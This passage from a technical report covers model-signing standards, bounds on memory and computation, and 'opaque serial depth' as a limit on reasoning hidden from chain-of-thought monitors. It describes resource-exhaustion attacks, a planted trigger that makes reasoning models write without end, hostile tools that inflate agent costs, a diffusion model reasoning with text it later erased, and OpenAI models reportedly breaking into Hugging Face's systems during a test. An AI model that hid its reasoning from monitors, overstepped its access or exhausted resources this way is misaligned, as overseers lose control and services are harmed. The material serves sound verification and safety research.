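The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard format for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate file, stored beside the model, with the list of hashes and a signature over the whole list. The producer can sign with its own key, with a company certificate, or through Sigstore. With Sigstore, the signer logs in to an existing account and the software creates a key for that signature, so the recipient checks an account name instead of obtaining a key in advance.

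A valid signature shows who signed a statement and that the statement hasn't been changed since, but the limit it gives can still be false.

A valid signature from a trusted signer does not prove a capability claim, since an honest and competent testing firm can still miss an effective method. CoSAI advises recipients to decide first whether they trust the signer, and says that if they do and the signature is valid, they "can believe the information contained in the attestation". That goes too far for capability claims, and CoSAI acknowledges elsewhere that signing does not guarantee a model's performance or robustness.

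An attacker can also get a malicious file signed through legitimate channels. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, describes the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a Python package. The first malicious versions came out of the project's own release process and carried valid attestations. The attackers uploaded later versions with a stolen password-like token, and these had no attestations. The attestations helped investigators work out how each version had been released, but a user who checked them would have had no warning about the first versions.

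### Where to put the claim

The OpenSSF format reserves space for extra annotations, but in June 2025 Maruseac and colleagues still listed support for them as future work. An *in-toto attestation* is a better place for the form. It is a signed statement with a subject, which identifies files by their hashes, and a *predicate*, which contains a claim about those files. Anyone may define a new predicate type. For Larch-8B, the subject would be the root hash and the predicate would be one column of the form.

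CoSAI's guidance already allows claims about a model's properties, such as a benchmark score, and allows outside parties to add such claims as separate attestations. The producer could then sign the memory claim, and the testing firm could sign the cyber claim. When the cyber claim expires, the firm could replace it without anyone signing the model again.

Producers can also attach a *bill of materials*, a machine-readable list of what a product contains. The two main formats have sections for AI. The AI profile in SPDX 3.0 has fields for training information, energy use, limitations, test metrics and a safety risk rating. The model card in CycloneDX 1.6 describes a model's architecture, data and intended uses, and can record a performance measure with its value and confidence interval. A producer could fit the number from the cyber claim into either format, but neither has a dedicated field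 for the elicitation budget or for which safeguards were off. Producers would have to put these in free text or custom fields, and may record them in different ways.

Liu and Tsai found the same problem with SLSA, a format for recording how software was built. Its general-purpose fields could hold the calibration data and build settings, but filling them in is optional. They call for a profile that requires these entries and gives them standard names. Model certificates also need required entries with standard names, because a program can't reject a claim for lacking an elicitation budget unless the format specifies where the budget goes.

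Software can already act on fields like these. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a computing cluster that read a model's CycloneDX bill of materials before deployment. The cluster refused the model because of its licence, even though its signature was valid. A cluster could use a similar rule to refuse a model whose capability claim had expired.

### Transparency logs and adoption

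A *transparency log* is a public record that can be added to, but nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single value remains, which it publishes. To prove that a certificate is in a log of a million entries, the operator supplies about 20 hashes. The recipient combines them with the certificate's hash and checks that the result equals the published value.

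If recipients accept only logged certificates, a producer can't privately show one customer a limit of 20% and another a limit of 10%. Signers can also watch the log for signatures they did not make, as Sigstore's documentation advises. Liu and Tsai suggest that independent parties publish their rebuild results in the log, so that a mismatch stays on record. But the log does not check whether a certificate is true.

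Some model hubs and producers have begun to sign models. NVIDIA puts a "Signed Models" badge on entries in its NGC catalogue, and recipients can verify these models with the OpenSSF tools. OpenSSF reports an experiment with Kaggle, Google's data-science platform, in which signatures tied models to their authors' identities. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* page gives instructions for checking its Granite models, using Sigstore for versions up to 4.2 and a conventional certificate from version 5.0. IBM still calls the feature experimental and warns that changes could break existing checks.

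These signatures cover the model files but not limits on memory or capability. Practice elsewhere is less advanced. Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models, and according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), many repositories offer little cryptographic assurance of where a model came from or how it has changed.

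## Bounding the memory and computation needed to run a model

A recipient can use a language model's configuration file, which lists the number of layers and their sizes, to calculate how much memory the model needs. The producer has to supply little more than a formula and the name of the program that runs the model. The example below uses Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, like the invented Larch-8B.

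### Memory

The memory needed to run a model is the sum of the memory for its weights, key-value cache and activations. A transformer, the standard design for language models, generates one token at a time, and each layer compares the newest token with all the earlier ones. This comparison, called *attention*, uses two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key and a value. The program stores these lists in the *key-value cache* so that it doesn't have to compute them again. *Activations* are the temporary results of each layer.

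Each layer splits attention among several *heads*, and in many models a group of heads shares one set of keys and values. The cache therefore depends on the number of key-value heads:

$$\text{bytes per token} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head size} \times \text{bytes per value}.$$

The 2 is there because the program stores both a key and a value. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8B model has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads, and a width of 4,096 divided among 32 attention heads, which makes the head size 128. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per value, each token takes

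$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes} = 128 \text{ KiB}.$$

A copy of the configuration on Hugging Face sets the maximum text length at 131,072 tokens, so a full cache takes 16 GiB (17.2 billion bytes), about as much as the weights. PaddleNLP's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B Files* lists four weight files totaling 15.0 "GB", which matches 8 billion 16-bit weights only if a gigabyte means $2^{30}$ bytes. Each conversation needs its own cache, so an 80-gigabyte graphics processor (GPU) can hold the weights and the caches for three full-length conversations, but not four.

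If Larch-8B has the same shape, its certified limit of 22 gigabytes is easy to check. The weights take 16 gigabytes and a cache for 32,768 tokens takes 4.3, which leaves 1.7 gigabytes for activations and other working space.

Working space is the hardest part to bound, because it depends on the program. A program that stores every comparison between tokens in a full-length prompt needs $32 \times 131{,}072^2 \times 2$ bytes, or 1 TiB, for a single layer. Better programs compute the comparisons in small pieces and never store them all. vLLM, an open-source program for running models, also splits long prompts into chunks. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, the widest temporary result in Llama-3.1-8B takes 56 MiB, instead of the 3.5 GiB needed for the whole prompt.

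The difference can be large in practice. In *Llama 3.1 8b Instruct*, a thread on a Hugging Face forum, a user who expected to need about 32 gigabytes ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU at around 60,000 tokens. After installing newer drivers and other software, the user ran the same model files with 128,000 tokens in about 50 gigabytes.

Programs also waste some of the cache memory they reserve. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) reports that reserving space for each request in advance wasted 60 to 80% of cache memory in real use. Allocating memory in small blocks, typically of 16 tokens, cut the waste to below 4%. Block allocation also makes the waste easy to bound. With 16-token blocks, each conversation leaves at most 15 places empty in its last block, or less than 2 MiB for Llama-3.1-8B.

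### Models that need a different formula

Counting a model's attention heads instead of its key-value heads gives a limit on cache memory that is true but far too high. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) gives the example of Llama-3-70B, which has 64 attention heads and 8 key-value heads. Using 64 instead of 8 raises the calculated cache size from 42 gigabytes to 336.

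Underestimating memory is worse than overestimating it, because it makes the certificate false. DeepSeek-V2-Lite stores a compressed form of its keys and values. *KV-LTM* (2026) calculates that a program which stores the decompressed form instead uses 8.9 times as much memory per token, even though the configuration file is the same. Other models, such as Qwen3.6-27B, cache keys and values in only some of their layers (*Minima-KV*, 2026). The remaining layers keep a record whose size doesn't grow with the text, and the certificate has to count that separately.

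Some models run the same layers several times. Raschka's *kv cache calculations* includes Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, which passes each token through its 48 layers four times and keeps a separate cache for each pass. Although it is a smaller model than Llama-3.1-8B, it needs 12 times as much cache per token.

| Model | What the program caches, at 16 bits | KiB per token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 key-value heads in 32 layers | 128 |
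| Qwen3.6-27B | 4 larger key-value heads in 16 of 64 layers | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Compressed keys and values in 27 layers | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | The same, decompressed | 270 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 16 key-value heads in 48 layers, four times | 1,536 |

### Operations

Engineers usually estimate the computation for one token as twice the number of weights, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. For Llama-3.1-8B this gives about $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ operations. The estimate is good for short texts but isn't an upper bound, because comparing a token with earlier tokens takes operations that involve no weights.

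In each layer, comparing the new token with one earlier token takes about $2 \times \text{width}$ operations, and adding that token's value to the result takes the same again. With $N$ weights, $L$ layers, width $d$ and $s$ tokens of context, the cost of one new token is about

$$2N + 4Lds.$$

At full length, the second term for Llama-3.1-8B is $4 \times 32 \times 4{,}096 \times 131{,}072 \approx 6.9 \times 10^{10}$. The total is $8.5 \times 10^{10}$, more than five times the usual estimate. The two terms are equal at about 31,000 tokens. In a transformer with 1.3 billion weights, *DiffuMamba* (2025) finds that attention accounts for about 83% of the operations at 65,000 tokens. The formula leaves out small steps such as exponentials, so a strict bound needs a margin for them.

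Adding up the operations for every token in a full-length text gives $6.6 \times 10^{15}$, about three times the usual estimate. Published formulas give different totals, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) traces the main difference to comparisons with later tokens, which a language model doesn't use but some programs compute and then discard. Computing them raises the total to $1.1 \times 10^{16}$, so a bound has to count the operations the program actually performs.

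Attention also affects how long a model takes to process a long text. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* that a machine with eight GPUs can need 60 seconds to process 128,000 tokens with Meta's largest Llama 3 model and 1,200 seconds to process a million, which is 20 times the time for about 8 times the text.

As with bytecode instructions, a limit on operations doesn't limit time. According to Singh, an Nvidia H100 GPU can perform at most 989.5 trillion operations and read at most 3.35 trillion bytes per second. At those speeds, the arithmetic for the last token of a full-length text takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, but reading the weights and the whole cache, about 33 gigabytes, takes about 10 milliseconds. Because this calculation assumes peak speeds, it gives only a minimum time, and a certificate would need a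 maximum.

### When the average is far from the worst case

A *mixture-of-experts* model divides part of each layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token. *UNREAL* (2026) counts the operations in the router, any shared experts and the selected experts. The configuration fixes how many experts the router selects, so the limit on operations holds whichever ones it picks. The memory limit normally has to include all the experts, because the router may send the next token to any of them.

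Time is less predictable. Large services spread the experts over several GPUs, and if most tokens go to experts on one GPU, the others have to wait for it. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RepetitionCurse*, derive the worst case. If each token uses $k$ experts and each of $D$ GPUs holds $E$ of them, the busiest GPU can receive

$$\frac{\min(k, E)}{k/D}$$

times its fair share of the work. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on eight GPUs, $k=8$ and $E=16$, so the ratio is 8. For Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8 experts, each GPU holds only one expert, so two GPUs must share the work and the ratio is 4. With inputs chosen to unbalance the load, Huang and colleagues increased the wait for the first token by 20 to 148%. The number of operations per token stayed within its limit throughout.

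An *early-exit* model stops partway through its layers when its confidence in the answer is high enough. If it stops after 8 of 32 identical layers, it does about a quarter of the work, but an upper bound has to assume that it runs all 32. For a looped model, the bound likewise has to use the largest number of passes that the program permits. If the model's own calculations determine the number and the program sets no maximum, the configuration gives no limit on the computation.

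Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. *Sponge examples*, which Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2020, are inputs designed to make a network use as much time or energy as possible. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) explains that in image networks, these inputs cancel the savings by leaving fewer zeros to skip. A bound that counts every multiplication still holds, but an average measured on ordinary photographs can be far too low. Tampering with training can have the same effect on every input, and *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) found that it could almost completely remove the benefit of these chips.

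### Systems that decide when to stop

One pass through an ordinary network always uses a bounded amount of memory and computation. But to write text, the program repeats the pass until the model produces an end token, and nothing in the weights guarantees that it ever will. Choosing tokens at random makes endless output unlikely but doesn't set a maximum length.

A model may also keep running past its context limit, because a program can discard old tokens. Singh describes StreamingLLM, which keeps only the first few tokens and the most recent ones, and can process streams of millions of tokens in a fixed amount of memory. This limits the memory such a system uses but not its total computation.

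An agent is a program that lets a model call tools and act on the results, which adds more loops. If it has a command line, it can write and run any program, so a limit on its resource use would have to cover every program it might write. It may also start other agents that do the same. A certificate can therefore bound an agent's resource use only if something outside the agent enforces a limit.

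Agents overspend even when nobody attacks them. *Token Budgets* (2026) collects 63 confirmed reports of agents exceeding their budgets between 2023 and 2026, across 18 software ecosystems. It also tests a way to prevent one cause, careless sharing of a budget between agents. The budget becomes a value in the program, and the compiler rejects code that tries to spend it more than once. An agent with 100,000 tokens that gives 40,000 to each of two helpers then has 20,000 left. If it could instead copy its full budget to each helper, the three agents could spend 300,000 in total.

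### Inputs chosen to cost the most

Attacks that increase a language model's resource use mostly work by making it generate more text. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) summarises the original sponge attack results, in which energy use and delay rose about thirtyfold on some language models, and one input increased a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

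Reasoning models are more exposed to attacks that lengthen their output because they write out intermediate steps before answering. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested short, natural-looking prompts on ten models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. The prompts produced 19,263 reasoning tokens on average, and responses were six to seven times as long as for ordinary questions. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) tested models into which an attacker had planted a hidden trigger. With the trigger present, the models consistently wrote until they reached the 4,000-token limit. A producer who measured average output length without the trigger would not have detected this.

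A limit on each response bounds the resources that response can use, but it doesn't protect a whole service. Liu and colleagues simulated a service with a limit of about 32,000 tokens per response, where one request in ten was malicious. The malicious requests used 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the number of ordinary requests the service could handle. The operator would also need to limit each user's total use.

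An attacker can get around a limit on each response by making an agent produce many responses. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, connected agents to hostile tools that still completed the task. The cost of a single request rose by up to 658 times and its energy use by 100 to 560 times. In *OverServe* (2026), an agent that normally made 5 calls made 40 under attack and reached its limit of 40 turns in every run. In another test, the attacked agent made 42 calls under the same limit. Evidently an agent can make more calls than its turn limit, so a certificate has to state whether the program limits turns or calls.

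### Guaranteed times in aircraft and cars

An aircraft's collision-avoidance system must always respond before a deadline. Engineers therefore estimate its *worst-case execution time*, the longest the program can take on a given processor. *Deep Neural Network Approach to Estimate Early Worst-Case Execution Time* (2021) contrasts two ways to do this. Testers can run the program on many inputs and record the longest time, but they can't be sure they tried the worst input or the worst starting state of the processor. Tools such as aiT and OTAWA instead analyse the compiled program and a description of the hardware to calculate a safe upper limit.

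The hardware has to be predictable for this to work. The same instruction can run quickly or slowly depending on whether the data it needs is in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. *Work-in-Progress* (2024) notes that GPUs are designed for good average speed and have features that make their timing harder to analyze. It presents a neural network processor with predictable timing, in which the compiler schedules reads and writes to external memory in advance.

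*Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) compiled small networks for Patmos, a processor built for timing analysis. One application was a model racing car whose controller had to respond every 100 milliseconds. The analysis could not guarantee that deadline without a particular software library, because the time that floating-point arithmetic takes is hard to predict.

A compiler can also plan memory in advance, because the size of every temporary result is known beforehand. Suppose a network's input takes 40 kilobytes and its three layers produce outputs of 60, 20 and 10 kilobytes. Each layer needs its input and output in memory together, so the three steps take 100, 80 and 30 kilobytes. The compiler can reserve 100 kilobytes and reuse the space, and the network will never need more while it runs. The Camelot analysis uses the same kind of reasoning, but here the sizes are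 already known.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) combines small aircraft collision-avoidance networks with lookup tables, and finds that both of its systems would fit in the memory of current avionics. It reports average times of 33 and 57 microseconds, far below the one second the systems have to respond. But it measured these averages on a workstation GPU, and certification would need a worst-case time on the processor in the aircraft.

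### Proof or run-time limit

The producer can prove a bound on memory or the number of operations from the configuration alone when the program makes a fixed number of passes and the input has a maximum length. One example is a model that reads a document and assigns it one label. To guarantee a running time, the producer also needs a processor whose timing can be analysed. On an ordinary GPU, a timer that stops the program is usually a better way to guarantee a time limit.

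When the model's own output determines how long it runs, the program needs a limit that the model can't change. An instruction to be brief isn't enough, because the model can ignore it. The proof then bounds the computation in each pass, and the run-time limit bounds the number of passes. Suppose an agent using Llama-3.1-8B may make at most 40 model calls, each covering at most 32,768 tokens of prompt and output. One call takes at most about $8.1 \times 10^{14}$ operations even if the program reprocesses the whole text, so 40 calls take at most about $3.2 \times 10^{16}$. Any tools need their own limits, and helper agents must share the same 40 calls, because the total would have no bound if every agent could start two more with 40 calls each.

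A recipient who runs the model can enforce these limits without trusting the producer. A customer of a hosted service has to rely on the provider or on attestation, and the certificate then has to cover the code that enforces the limits as well as the weights.

A limit on resources doesn't guarantee that the task will finish. A producer can publish how often ordinary tasks reach the limit, for several values of the limit. If 1 task in 1,000 needs more than 40 calls, a recipient may accept the occasional failure, but a rate of 1 in 5 would make the limit useless in practice.

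## Bounding the reasoning a model can do without writing it down

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers call this text the *chain of thought*. A developer can use a second model to check it for signs that the first is planning something harmful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors come from several AI companies and research groups, recommends this monitoring but warns that it may be fragile. A monitor can only catch reasoning that the model writes down, so a certified limit on unwritten reasoning would help. The limit researchers have worked out is on the number of unwritten steps that must happen one after another.

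### Why long reasoning has to appear in the text

Some calculations can't be split among computers. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a very large fixed number, and repeating this on the result 10,000 times. No one knows a shortcut that works without the factors of the fixed number, so a thousand computers would finish little sooner than one.

A transformer is good at work that can be split into parts and done in parallel, and bad at work in which each step depends on the one before. To produce one token, it runs through its layers once. Each layer uses the results of the layer below, for the current token and all the earlier ones, so information moves up through the layers and forward through the text but never back down. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a written token, which the program feeds in at the start of the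 next pass. The talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* shows this in a diagram where every path from the top layer back to the bottom goes through a visible token. If a task needs more dependent steps than one pass allows, the model has to write down some of its working.

### A definition that doesn't count layers

The number of layers is an imprecise measure of how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, because it isn't clear what should count as a layer, and an attention layer does more than a simple multiplication. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, instead count steps in a *circuit*, which breaks a calculation into gates that each do one simple operation. A gate may combine two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to a single number, such as replacing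 negative values with zero. The circuit's *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Gates on separate branches can work at the same time, so their counts aren't added together.

Many circuits compute the same function, and the depth of a network $f_\theta$ is that of the shallowest one:

$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\; \max_{P \text{ in } C}\; \text{length}(P).$$

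Here $C$ is any circuit that computes $f_\theta$, and $P$ is a path through it. The size of $C$ may grow only as a polynomial in the number of weights. Without that rule, a giant table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a fairly shallow circuit for any network.

To apply this to a language model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues join all its passes into one large circuit and mark the points whose contents people can read, such as tokens. The *opaque serial depth* is the greatest depth between one readable point and the readable points that feed it. In an ordinary language model, every token is readable, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of a single pass, even if the model writes thousands of tokens.

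### Working out a bound

The algorithm starts at each readable point and works backwards. At every operation it adds that operation's depth to the largest depth among the operations that feed it, and it stops when it reaches another readable point. Adding $n$ numbers counts as $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ steps, because gates can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the products, and the hidden neurons then replace any negative total with zero.

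- In the first hidden layer, each neuron has only one input, so there is nothing to add. The multiplication takes 1 step and the replacement takes 1, which makes 2.
- In the second, the four multiplications happen together in 1 step, adding the products takes 2, and the replacement takes 1, which makes 4.
- The output takes 1 step to multiply and 2 to add, which makes 3.

The bound is $2+4+3=9$. Widening the hidden layers from 4 neurons to 4,000 would raise it only to 29, because each of the two sums would take 12 steps instead of 2.

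They also worked out bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The 1B model has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the last 512 tokens, and each has a depth of 169. The other four cover the whole text and have a depth of $151 + 2\log_2 T$ for a text of $T$ tokens, or 181 at the maximum of 32,768. Reading in a token and choosing the next one take 48 steps in all, so the bound is

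$$22 \times 169 + 4 \times 181 + 48 = 4{,}490.$$

| Model | Formula | Bound at maximum length | Bound from automatic calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | $4{,}370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | $6{,}036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | $8{,}482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 | 14,856 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to 20 steps. The calculator published by Brown-Cohen and colleagues reads the code that defines the model and takes a few seconds, while checking a calculation by hand can take hours. Its bounds are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand because it misses some shortcuts. For example, it may count adding a constant to a sum as a separate step, when the constant could be one more number in the sum.

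### Why any circuit gives a valid bound

The true depth is the minimum over all circuits that compute the model, so the depth of any one of them is an upper bound. The producer can use whatever circuit the model's code suggests. A poor choice gives a looser bound that is still correct, as with the multipliers in the memory example at the start of this report. The circuit's depth doesn't depend on the values of the weights, so a recipient can check the bound without them.

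Nobody has a practical way to find the minimum circuit depth a calculation needs, because that would mean ruling out every shallower circuit. Calculations can be much shallower than they look. Suppose a table assigns each number from 1 to 1,000 another number in that range, and the task is to start at 17 and look up the next number 512 times. Doing the lookups one at a time takes 512 steps, but a program can finish in nine rounds by working out, for all 1,000 numbers at once, where two lookups lead, then four, then eight, and so on up to 512.

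As a result, two upper bounds don't reliably show which of two models is deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their calculator on a 28-layer mixture-of-experts model and got 4,096, against 11,268 for the 48-layer Gemma 3 12B. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower, but they used a text of 512 tokens for the first model and the maximum length for the second. Engels, McDougall and colleagues later ran the calculator on the newer Gemma 4 family (*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, 2026) and found the reverse, with 21,235 for the 26B mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for the larger 31B model, which uses all its weights for every token.

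### Designs that raise the depth

Architecture can change the depth far more than size does. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ the number of tokens in the text, $D$ the number of values each layer outputs for a token, and $R$ the number of reasoning steps. The formulas come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues and leave out constant factors.

| Design | How one pass affects later ones | Opaque serial depth |
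|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Written tokens return to the first layer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network | Layers also pass a hidden state from token to token | $(L+T)\log D$ |
| Continuous chain of thought | The last layer's numbers go straight back to the first layer | $L R (\log T + \log D)$ |
| Unreadable long-term memory | The model stores numbers and reads them back in later conversations | No limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

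If Gemma 3 1B reasoned for 1,000 steps by feeding its last layer's numbers back in instead of writing readable tokens, its bound would rise from 4,490 to about 4.5 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer architectures that need a written chain of thought for serial reasoning, other things being equal, until there are equally good ways to inspect a model's internal activity.

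### Deciding what counts as readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to the user to decide which points are readable, but suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether somebody who sees only those points can answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to consider what training rewarded. Training on human writing gives tokens roughly the meanings that people give them, but rewarding the model for solving problems may gradually change what the tokens mean.

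Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the second approach into rules. They did the work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A point in the calculation counts as readable under these conditions:

- The model first learned to produce its outputs there by imitating material that people understand, which may include code, images or text from other models.
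- Virtually all the possible outputs are tokens that got their meaning from that training.
- Nobody has altered the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data.

The last condition closes a loophole. A developer could build a model that reasons in unreadable numbers, then add a translator that turns the numbers into long passages of text and back after every step. The text would look like a chain of thought but would only encode the numbers. Sheffield and colleagues also exclude any point through which training passes correction signals backwards from later steps, because these signals could push the point's contents towards whatever helps the next step.

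These conditions depend only on the architecture, the training recipe and how the developer plans to run the model. A developer can therefore determine the depth before training begins, while the design is still easy to change. Ordinary later training, including training that rewards solving problems, doesn't affect the result, even if it leaves the text garbled.

They also changed the circuit rules so that a gate may compute any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, and a circuit may have at most $10^{26}$ gates. This fixed limit replaces the polynomial rule, which has a clear meaning only for a series of ever larger networks. Two 16-bit numbers fit into one 32-bit value, and one gate can do several operations that previously counted separately. These savings and some further rearrangement lower the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954 without any change to the model, so a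 certificate must include the rules used to calculate its bound.

For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, their estimate is

$$L\,(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17).$$

For Llama-3.1-8B at its maximum length, this is about $32 \times (48 + 17 + 17) = 2{,}624$, based on the configuration figures in the previous section.

Among open models that write out a chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. If the computation used for training keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect the depth of ordinary transformers to grow by only about 22% a year. They also found a flaw in their measure, which counts some steps that can't be doing any dangerous reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, repeatedly rescales small groups of 16 numbers. This adds about 12,200 steps to one path, though it uses no learned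 weights. The researchers suggest that a company in this position could justify leaving such steps out, though it would have to disclose a few details.

### One model, two bounds

A bound on unwritten reasoning can depend heavily on a single decision about what counts as readable, as with Google DeepMind's model DiffusionGemma. The model starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, rather than writing one token after another. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends its guesses about which token belongs there.

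Engels and colleagues calculated a bound on DiffusionGemma's depth under two assumptions. If the blended guesses are unreadable, a path can run through all 48 revisions, and the bound is 608,016. This is 28.6 times the bound for Gemma 4 26B, the model DiffusionGemma is based on. If the guesses are readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma's. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the larger bound is about three times its usual depth.

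They then tested whether the guesses were readable. At each position they kept only tokens the model gave a probability above 3%, and the model's scores on coding, mathematics and science tests did not fall. On 800 real user prompts, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled a token that ended up at or near the same position, even in the first revisions. Most of the hidden information was therefore a draft of the final text.

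The model sometimes reasoned with text that it later replaced. In one task, it had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and only then replaced it, so the finished text did not show that step.

Sheffield and colleagues count DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model anyway, because nothing in its initial training gave the blended numbers a clear meaning for people. They doubt tools for interpreting such numbers will keep working as well on larger models. The two groups also seem to disagree about models that feed a mixture of several possible tokens into the next step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would treat the mixture as readable, but under the Redwood rules it isn't.

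A certificate could use either of DiffusionGemma's bounds, but the lower one would need retesting after a large amount of training on rewards. It depends on tests of one trained model, and Engels and colleagues warn that such training could make the numbers between revisions more opaque. The higher bound would still hold, because it doesn't depend on anyone being able to read those numbers.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that there is no clean definition of "readable" and that users must make judgement calls. Sheffield and colleagues considered a more formal rule, which would count any point that passes on only a few bits at a time as readable. They didn't adopt it as their main definition, partly because a model that reasoned in invented symbols would satisfy it.

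### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model GPT-6 Astra used *recurrent depth*. Such a model, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. Looping reduces the number of weights needed, but each pass still takes compute, as with Ouro in the previous section, and adds steps that nobody can read.

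Kahn (2026) collected the reactions in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to have crossed one of the few red lines that AI companies recognise. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the design "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on the models' chains of thought to work out what happened when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July. Several experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who once worked on governance at OpenAI, wrote that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and asked for an industry standard with proper technical specifications.

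Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied publicly that the depth of the computation graph for the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". According to Kahn, Pachocki and several colleagues said the report had caused undue alarm, because OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture and said that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting weaker for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture.

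*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an online analysis, describes the statement as reassuring. It argues that a model with 32 layers run twice is no harder to monitor than one with 64 layers run once, and offers a guess that Astra uses three or four loops. It also quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, who said that Astra might have a "dial" for the number of loops that OpenAI had set low but could easily turn up. This is technically possible, since Huginn, a small research model, can use 64 loops even though it was rarely trained with that many.

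### What an outsider would need

GPT-4's depth isn't public, so Pachocki's statement doesn't give a number for Astra's. If GPT-4's depth is 4,000, Astra's could be up to 8,000, and if it is 10,000, Astra's could be up to 20,000. Sheffield and colleagues say that outsiders don't know the depth of any closed model, but Sheffield's group would be surprised to find one above about 34,000. They also think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models.

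Someone checking the claim would need a figure for GPT-4 or a public model, calculated by the same rules and at a stated text length. They would also need to know which outputs OpenAI counted as readable, how many loops the program allows, and whether Astra would perform better with more loops. Finally, they would need evidence that OpenAI runs the architecture it described, which requires the methods for verifying hidden models covered later in this report.

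Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, would supply much of this. Companies would regularly report the range of depths across their models, using a published method. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes used only internally. Outside evaluators would verify the reports. They could do this without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and offering them a confidential way to report false statements. This would be cheap and would protect trade secrets, but it would add those employees to the trusted base.

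Redwood Research suggests stating each depth as a multiple of an open model's. Pachocki's statement already has this form, except that it uses GPT-4 as the reference. If OpenAI used an open model such as Gemma 3 27B instead, anyone could turn the claim into a number.

Under the proposal, companies would also test directly whether their models can hide reasoning from a monitor and publish how they trade performance against monitorability.

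### Whether low depth means little hidden reasoning

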